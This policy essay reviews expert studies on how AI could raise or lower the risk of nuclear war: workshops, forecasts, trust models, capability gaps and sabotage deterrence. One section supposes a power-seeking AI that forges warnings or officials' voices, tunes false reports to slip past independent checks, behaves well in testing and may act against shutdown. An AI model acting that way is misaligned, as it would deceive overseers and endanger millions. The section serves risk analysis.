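Lindsay argues in his 2024 paper that AI's effect on national security is indeterminate, which is different from expecting the effect to be small. AI can change military power, the cost of war, what states demand and how uncertain they are, and governments will make different choices about how to use it. Horowitz also thinks evidence is lacking, and expects the effect to change as people learn how far to trust AI. Boulanin did not expect AI to transform nuclear strategy soon, but had no doubt that it could either strengthen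 or weaken stability.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) recall their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. This suggests that AI would raise the risk of nuclear war in some ways and lower it in others, but these effects would cancel out only if they were about the same size, and nobody has measured them.

An analyst can doubt the hype about military AI and still expect it to matter. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about how military AI might transform deterrence. But according to another article in the Texas National Security Review collection, people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. If so, AI could make little difference over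 the next five years but a larger one over the next twenty.

### What would count as evidence

We would learn very little from another ten years without a nuclear war, since even the past 77 years are compatible with very different levels of risk. We would learn more from how militaries and governments behave.

The skeptics would look right if militaries canceled AI warning projects that failed their tests, or if a state improved its AI for tracking missiles and its rivals neither built more launchers nor raised their alert levels. Their case would also be stronger if records of a serious crisis showed officials checking AI's conclusions against the raw data before briefing their leaders.

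These analysts would look wrong if a state began using machine learning for missile warning and then reduced the number of officers on watch, or if an AI error sent a serious false alarm to a national leader. It would be especially strong evidence against them if a government adopted launch on warning because it feared a rival's AI-enabled conventional forces, since the risk would rise even if nobody put AI in a nuclear system. The chatbot's false report in spring 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo already counts slightly against them, because officials caught the mistake so late.

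## Which assumptions divide the experts?

Because there is so little evidence about AI in nuclear forces, researchers have often gathered experts and asked them what they expect. Most of these experts think AI could make nuclear war more likely. They disagree about how, and much of their disagreement is about things other than AI, such as why the Cold War never became a nuclear war.

### RAND's workshops

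The RAND study by Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first workshop in Santa Monica. They imagined future conflicts and looked for uses of AI that might interest the countries involved. In one scenario, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. In another, the New START treaty collapsed and Russia gained a large lead in strategic weapons. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably be destabilizing in a future standoff, though they also supposed that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter.

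The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven worked on AI, five on national security, three on both and four on neither. They disagreed considerably about whether AI should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted to keep such decisions strictly in human hands, and others called that unrealistic. Geist and Lohn had the impression that younger participants were more comfortable with AI advising leaders.

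The third group, in Arlington, Virginia, discussed how governments could respond. Eight of its 15 members focused on nuclear issues, five on AI and two on how the military buys equipment. Most of the AI specialists worked on policy, not research. The group reached no consensus on whether states could fool an AI used to find their missiles, possibly because most members did not know the technical methods.

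Geist and Lohn sorted the arguments into three camps:

- **Complacents** think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI, even in 2040. Some would say that judging escalation takes such broad understanding that a machine better at it than people would be better at nearly everything.
- **Alarmists** think AI will make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance, and some would keep it out of every nuclear decision. A few had worked on earlier algorithms for such tasks and had come away uneasy about how inept they were.
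- **Subversionists** expect enemies to trick or hack AI. This could be good or bad for stability, depending on whether the AI is hunting for missiles or warning of an attack.

Even if the Complacents are right about the technology, the Alarmists could be right about the danger, because a rival may react to AI that doesn't work. The Complacents were also right that there are no data from a nuclear war, but other parts of their technical case have weakened because AI improved faster than many people expected in 2017. Horowitz cites a survey from that year in which AI researchers expected, on average, to wait about 45 years for an algorithm that could do mathematical research. By 2026, AI systems were producing new mathematical proofs.

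Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that AI had significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because RAND chose whom to invite, and Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. The workshops may therefore have had too few Complacents.

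### Three regions, three sets of worries

SIPRI gathered a more international group for a two-year project that ended in 2020. It held workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo and New York, and the participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories. Boulanin and colleagues, who wrote the final report, started from the hypothesis that AI's effect on nuclear risk would vary by region. SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* collects the experts' essays in three regional volumes.

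The Euro-Atlantic authors mostly agreed that AI would not transform nuclear strategy unless it could credibly threaten a country's ability to retaliate. They saw no such system in 2019, though the United States was testing Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that might one day track submarines. They worried more that Russia might react to American technology by building more nuclear weapons or adopting a more offensive doctrine. SIPRI cautioned that the Cold War seemed to have shaped how these authors saw the problem.

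In East Asia, experts talked more about the gap between strong and weak states. A Chinese participant feared that AI-enabled American forces could turn China's second strike into a "third strike." China might suffer several attacks in a row and have nothing left to retaliate with, so it would have to take countermeasures in advance. That would put pressure on its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, although the participant said the policy had not changed. According to SIPRI's East Asian volume, weaker states may accept the risks of AI because they are more afraid of being caught off guard. Japanese and South Korean authors wrote some of the fullest discussions of arms control. Their countries have no nuclear weapons but would be in the middle of a war between their neighbors.

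The South Asian volume of SIPRI's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) collects essays on how AI could become the focus of an arms race. Workshop participants thought a repeat of the 1983 Soviet false alarm was unlikely in South Asia outside a deep crisis or war, because India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems for missile attack at the time. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, sees the danger in conventional forces, where AI could make weapons faster, attacks easier to deny and decisions more rushed.

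These differences affect which measures would reduce the risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan, for example, might gain more from an agreement about drones near their border than from better missile warning.

### What SIPRI concluded in 2020

Boulanin and colleagues concluded that AI's effect depends partly on which side gets it. AI that helps the stronger of two rivals could leave the weaker side unsure of its deterrent. If the weaker side catches up, each may accept that it is vulnerable and behave more carefully. A third rival complicates this because AI that helped India match China, for example, might also widen India's lead over Pakistan.

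Premature adoption was a particular worry. A state that fears being left behind, especially a technologically weaker one, might lower its safety standards to deploy AI sooner. In a nuclear force, even a fault in a peripheral system could have dramatic consequences. Workshop participants generally agreed that states should take the time to learn AI's limits first. This concern about haste would not apply to a state that spent ten years testing a warning system before using it.

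Boulanin and colleagues also found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear war. They expected political tension, poor communication and misread signals to matter at least as much. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, their co-author Petr Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

Participants in Stockholm and New York disagreed about whether AI could cause a repeat of the 1983 false alarm. Some argued that officers would trust a learned system more than the old software because it detected launches better, and so would check it less. A Russian expert replied that such alarms "happen all the time" and that nuclear-armed states have learned to compare several systems before acting. On this view, states would use a different algorithm, trained on different data, for each system. Others doubted that every state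 would have the money or the patience for this. One participant proposed that the people who run the warning system should never authorize a launch.

The Russian expert was right about how officers caught past false alarms, but comparing algorithms helps only if the algorithms do not make the same mistakes.

The idea of fully automating nuclear command made all the participants uncomfortable. Five years later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) still found broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but differing views on how to ensure it.

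### What surveys have asked

Although workshops are good at producing arguments, they are a poor way to learn how many experts accept them. This is also true of two later discussions in Washington's policy community. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarizes a roundtable of nuclear and AI specialists, officials and academics, and the federation held another in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the first roundtable and was a partner in the second. People who accept such invitations may well be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

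In Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median forecast was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters, as reported in PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, according to Open Nuclear Network (2024).

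Spread evenly over 20 years, these forecasts imply a risk of about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. They cover nuclear catastrophe from every cause, so they do not isolate the effect of AI. That effect would also be hard to see in such a survey. If AI raised the experts' yearly figure by a tenth, their forecast for 2045 would rise only from 5 to about 5.5 percent, an increase one-eighth the size of the gap between the two groups.

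It is unclear which group to believe, because the experts know more about nuclear weapons, the superforecasters have better forecasting records, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars 20 years ahead. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how much the two groups agree about nuclear use and its consequences.

Another set of forecasts did cover AI. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), professional forecasters at the prediction site Metaculus estimated how likely states were to put neural networks into nuclear command and control. Two people could agree on that likelihood and still disagree completely about whether adoption would be dangerous.

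Researchers would learn more by asking each expert to estimate the chance of nuclear war by 2045 twice, once assuming that nuclear-armed states use machine learning to assess missile warnings and once assuming that they do not, with everything else the same. The difference would be that expert's estimate of AI's effect. Researchers could then ask for separate estimates for war started by a false alarm and war started by a deliberate first strike, to find out where the experts disagree.

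### Trust that rises, falls and settles

Horowitz's 2026 model tries to show how optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times. It compares how well people think a technology works with how well it really works:

trust error = perceived effectiveness − actual effectiveness

In the first stage, the trust error is positive, meaning people expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to harm strategic stability at this stage, because officers might accept a false warning or leaders might take chances in a crisis because they overestimate their surveillance. The danger is smaller if a military never puts the technology into service.

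People then begin to underrate the technology, because accidents and disappointments put them off even as it keeps improving. Horowitz's example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available.

In the third stage, experience brings the error close to zero. Horowitz thinks training can speed this up, and that people who use AI in daily life may judge it more accurately.

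Geist and Lohn's participants had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. They agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI gained a new capability, such as tracking missiles or advising on escalation. If that happened in peacetime, states might have time to make the system reliable before they needed it. Eventually the system could make fewer errors than people and so improve stability. Horowitz adds the second stage, in which a good system can still do harm because nobody believes its output.

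The model is plausible, but Horowitz calls his curve notional. Much of his evidence comes from business and older military technology, and he notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment. The stages could also repeat, because officers who have learned how much to trust one version of a system may know much less about its replacement.

Trusting AI only as much as its reliability warrants also solves only part of the problem. If AI could find nearly all of a rival's missiles, a government that correctly believed this would have more reason to strike first than one that doubted it. Horowitz acknowledges that AI in conventional forces could threaten stability even if states were as careful as possible with AI in nuclear systems.

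### Who takes the risks

Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after an attack take fewer risks with AI. They have less to gain from a faster or more automatic system, and so less reason to accept an unreliable one. He thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.

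Like Horowitz, participants in the East Asian workshop expected weaker states to accept more risk. But those states may not be able to build the AI they want. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to do much for North Korea's nuclear forces in the near term because the country's research was so limited. American commanders have also shown more interest in AI lately, despite having the world's most secure missile submarines. Horowitz calls his claim an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

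### Five assumptions

| Assumption | AI lowers the risk if | AI raises the risk if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It makes fewer errors than the people and software it replaces | It fails in situations nobody tested, or enemies fool it | Good results on routine sensor data, none from a nuclear attack |
| Speed of adoption | Militaries test it thoroughly first | Fear of falling behind makes them rush | Slow in nuclear forces, fast in conventional ones |
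| Confidence in retaliation | States feel able to wait out an alarm | States fear losing their weapons and plan to launch early | Strong for American submarines, weaker for small arsenals |
| Why the Cold War stayed cold | Safeguards prevented nuclear war and can catch AI's errors too | Luck prevented it, and AI adds new ways to fail | Officers caught the known false alarms, but mostly in peacetime |
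| Rivals' perceptions | Rivals judge AI accurately or do not fear it | Rivals assume the worst and build more weapons | Russian and Chinese specialists are worried, but often more about missile defense |

The fourth row reflects normal accident theory. People who expect complex systems to fail will see AI as another source of failure. Horowitz notes that people who credit planning and training for the Cold War nuclear safety record can reasonably think AI's risks are manageable.

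Confidence in being able to retaliate probably matters most, because it affects several of the other assumptions. A government that is sure its submarines would survive an attack can adopt AI slowly, worry less about a rival's software and wait for a second sensor to confirm an alarm. All of this is hard for a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes.

### The same AI, three answers

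A small calculation shows how much the verdict depends on such assumptions. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. Of this, 0.4 points come from false warnings, 0.4 from pre-emption, in which a government strikes first because it expects to be attacked, and 0.2 from everything else. These figures are invented. If AI multiplies the first risk by f and the second by p, then:

yearly risk = 0.4f + 0.4p + 0.2

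Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent, made up of 0.4 percentage points from false warnings, 0.4 from pre-emption and 0.2 from other causes. If AI halves the risk from false warnings but raises the risk of pre-emption by half, because it makes hidden missiles easier to find, the first falls to 0.2 and the second rises to 0.6. The total is still 1 percent.

Now suppose three analysts accept these effects of AI but disagree about where today's risk comes from.

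| Main danger today | False warning | Pre-emption | Other causes | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warnings | 0.6 falls to 0.3 | 0.2 rises to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Both equally | 0.4 falls to 0.2 | 0.4 rises to 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Pre-emption | 0.2 falls to 0.1 | 0.6 rises to 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The first analyst would conclude that AI cuts the risk of nuclear war by a fifth, and the third that it raises the risk by a fifth. They already agree about AI, so more research on it would not settle their disagreement, which is about history and what frightens governments.

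The two risks are also connected, because a government that fears its missiles could be destroyed is more likely to believe a false alarm. If that fear canceled half of the reduction in risk from false warnings, the second analyst's total would be 1.1 percent instead of 1.0.

Timing can change the answer too. Suppose AI has no effect on pre-emption, but raises the second analyst's risk from false warnings by half for five years, while officers trust the AI too much, and then cuts that risk to half its original level. The total would be 1.2 percent a year at first and 0.8 percent afterward, so the average would take ten years to return to 1 percent. If militaries replaced the system every ten years with one unfamiliar enough to restart the cycle, AI would bring no lasting benefit. Replacing it more often would raise the average risk, and commercial AI models now change within months.

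## Does the answer change if AI becomes far more capable?

Most of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons assumes AI that does particular jobs and sometimes gets them wrong. Geist and Lohn concentrated on this kind of AI when they set out possible futures in 2018, and they put aside two extremes. They expected nuclear risk to stay about the same if AI research stalled. If it produced superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, they expected the world to become unrecognizable. In their view, a benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, and a hostile one would have many ways to destroy humanity besides nuclear strikes.

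RAND's three camps also disagreed about superintelligence. Complacents doubted that it would ever exist, but thought that if it did, it would probably be safer than people. Alarmists expected it to arrive eventually and to destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident. Subversionists thought it would be too clever for an enemy to trick or for its owners to control.

Excluding superintelligence was reasonable in 2018, when most AI experts did not see it as imminent. But that choice also excluded the years just before superintelligence, when nuclear-armed governments would be watching a rival approach it.

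### How soon it might matter

That period may have begun. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Largely because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

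Forecasts of AI progress have changed a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's earlier scenario. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The two figures measure different things, but even under the group's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many others remain skeptical.

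New missile submarines take much longer to design and build than the forecast time until AI becomes far more capable. If the forecasts are even roughly right, the nuclear forces in service at that point will be mostly the ones that exist today.

Far more capable AI could make nuclear war more likely by destroying a rival's ability to retaliate, by frightening a rival into attacking first, or by deceiving the people who control the weapons. It could also make war less likely by preventing errors and helping to settle disputes.

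### Could a large lead end retaliation?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any all-out attack would bring devastating retaliation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways a state could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the network that carries the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

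Better software would not remove all the obstacles to destroying submarines, disabling command bunkers, or intercepting missiles. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be a disaster. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and would be hard to destroy even if an attacker knew where they were. A defense against Russian missiles would need reliable data on their decoys, which Russia could corrupt by staging misleading tests. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop an underwater drone or a bomb that agents had smuggled into the country.

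Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks. A cyberattack that delayed a launch order might give the attacker time to find more launchers. But the attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to practice on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. British submarine commanders also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, so cutting the network might not prevent retaliation.

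*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) replies that most of these obstacles are financial. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military equipment to about a tenth by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

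His example is a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. Defending would become cheaper than attacking if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only match the missile's $1 million price, and the other side could still add decoys for much less.

Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration took 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went on building and launching rockets. If AI made research, development and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale points out that some of that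 cost also pays for mental work. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Savings that large seem plausible for specialized components, but less so for metal and fuel.

Time is a separate limit. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Counting from the moment of a breakthrough, the period in which a rival is exposed is roughly:

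window = time to notice + time to respond − time to deploy

Winter-Levy worries more about improved analysis, which nobody outside can see, than about huge construction projects. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a state learns to find launchers in satellite images it already collects, and has the software in use after a year. If its rival finds out after two years and needs three more to build decoys and tunnels, the rival is exposed for four years. If the breakthrough instead requires a new fleet of satellites that takes six years to launch, the rival might notice after a year, need three more to respond, and be ready two years before the fleet is.

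A vulnerable state can close the first kind of window by taking precautions before it notices anything. Decoy trucks and netting over roads do not require advanced AI. Other precautions carry risks, since launchers that drive faster have more accidents and officers with advance permission to fire may misuse it.

Pimpale and his opponents agree that a long lead would be dangerous, but disagree mainly about how long one would last. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for the next few years, because satellites and interceptors take time to build and militaries are slow to adopt new technology. When Rodriguez interviewed them in November 2025, a year before the latest forecasts, they already considered very rapid AI progress the case most likely to prove them wrong.

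### Attacking before the lead arrives

A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it in three years may attack before then. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. States have a reason to attack if they believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, even if they are wrong. In 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd similarly listed instability during the race as one of five hard national security problems that AGI poses.

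The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage is feasible because AI data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most labs have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

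Under MAIM, states would announce what they would not tolerate, the main example being a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They would respond to violations in steps, starting with mild sabotage. They would also build up inspections that could eventually replace spying and threats.

The proposal borrows its name from mutual assured destruction but works differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that this may not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about the same as one whose project gets sabotaged. Let V be the value of winning, c the cost of trying and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worthwhile when:

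(1 − s) × V > c

If winning is worth 100 and trying costs 5, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to make racing pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it does not stop the race, because it makes the racing state spend money on protection and because ignoring repeated warnings would reveal that state's intentions. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but in making it they concede much of Rehman's point about deterrence.

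Other critics doubt that states would see the danger in time. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI systems could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also examines the forecast that countries would even bomb computing and energy infrastructure.

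That last step matters most for the risk of nuclear war. Hacking a data center is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, but firing missiles at one inside a nuclear-armed state might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence by sabotage becomes unstable if missile strikes are the only option left. This could happen just because AI companies improved their cybersecurity, which they have good reason to do. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced model. Under MAIM, states should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed, but leaving a project open to foreign saboteurs also makes it easier to steal from.

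An attack on a data center could also escalate a conflict unintentionally. If a military ran its intelligence software there, it might see the attack as an attempt to blind it before a larger strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That seems right, though a government that had publicly promised to stop a rival might find it harder to back down.

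States have reasons not to use nuclear weapons to stop a rival's AI progress. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to prevent a Soviet bomb. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while the consequences of losing an AI race are unclear. An AI lead may also matter less than they fear. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they can't make it give up things it values highly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that they must build first, since rivals may believe them.

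### Is the race worth winning?

Preventive war becomes less likely if countries don't race to build AGI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of such a race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, it endangers everyone, including the winner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice. The table shows what a country gains, and only the order of the numbers matters.

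| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out most of the danger. Suppose the added risk of war or of losing control of AI lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points whenever either races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth −1.5. Each country now wants to race only if it expects the other to, so credible evidence of restraint could end the race.

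The result depends on the size of the added risk, and a government that considered it small would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If they are right, racing would be even less attractive.

### An AI that deceives people

A very capable system could also cause a nuclear war that no government wanted. If its goals conflicted with those of its developers, it might seek power, and people in nuclear command could obstruct it or be useful to it. Even without the authority to launch weapons, it could plant false signs of an attack, send a convincing message in an official's voice, or make two rivals suspect each other of sabotage.

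The usual safeguards assume that errors are accidental, so a mistake that gets past one independent check will probably be caught by the next. A system that understood the checks could privately try thousands of false reports and send only one that would pass all of them. The same checks would then offer far less protection. Testing might not reveal the problem, since the system could behave well until it was in use.

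Some obstacles are physical, since an AI system cannot hack equipment that has no connection to it. The American procedure also requires two people to act on a coded order. A system that could not forge the order might still try to persuade someone authorized to give it. Persuasion is harder to rule out, especially if officials already depend on AI for most of what they know about a crisis.

A far more capable AI's motives are also uncertain. If it needed electricity and new chips, it would have reason to avoid a war that destroyed power stations and factories. That reason would be weaker if it expected people to shut it down or underestimated how far a war would spread.

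In a 2025 RAND study of extinction risk, Michael Vermeer and colleagues concluded that even a war using all the world's nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. They thought an AI system trying to cause extinction would also need control of important physical systems, the ability to deceive people or win their help, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. This offers some reassurance about extinction but very little about nuclear war, because a system would need much less to provoke an exchange of ten warheads, and might do so without intending any deaths.

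Fear of losing control of AI can itself push states toward conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would have reason for alarm if it let AI systems design their own successors with minimal oversight. Allies who were confident that the country would never attack them could not be as confident that its AI systems wouldn't.

Governments can reduce this risk by keeping such systems away from nuclear command until they know how to control them. In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome to governments and AI developers to prevent reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association. But an AI system outside nuclear command could still cause a crisis by deceiving people through ordinary news and messages.

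### An AI that both sides trust

Far more capable AI could also remove many of the errors that make current systems dangerous. A system that understood how satellites and missiles work could recognize an odd reflection even if it had never seen one like it. It might notice that an adviser's plan rested on a mistaken belief about the enemy.

More capable AI could also help settle disputes. In the bargaining model of war, one state's secret strength can lead to war. A trusted AI system could examine that state's secret weapons and tell its rival only how much they change the odds of winning. The two states could then agree on a deal without the rival learning how the weapons work.

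The obstacle is trust, which greater intelligence does not automatically create. A rival would have to know that nobody had tampered with the system and that it did not favor the country that built it. The more persuasive the system was, the harder it might be to tell good advice from manipulation. States could start with tasks where people can check the answer. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI could help inspect data centers, and human inspectors could visit some of the same sites.

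### Which older arguments still apply

Horowitz explicitly limits his analysis to AI that performs specific tasks and leaves out AGI. Many other arguments about AI in nuclear forces have the same limit, even when it is unstated.

| Argument about current AI | Does it apply to far more capable AI? |
|---|---|
| AI fails on cases unlike its training data | Less, if it can reason about new situations |
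| AI has no real nuclear attacks to learn from | Partly, because nobody could check its estimates against past cases |
| People learn from experience how far to trust a system | Less, because new models arrive too quickly and one might hide its faults |
| An alarm's value depends on how likely an attack already was | Yes |
| Two sensors share one mistake if the same AI reads both | Yes, and people may be less willing to question a brilliant system |
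| Missiles and submarines take time to move, build and test | Yes, though AI may shorten the building and testing |
| States sure of retaliation take fewer risks with AI | Yes, for as long as they stay sure |

The last row could change the most. The United States, for example, has good reason to adopt AI slowly today because of its missile submarines. If American officials believed that a Chinese breakthrough would expose those submarines within two years, they would face the pressures that weaker nuclear powers face now, even if they were wrong.
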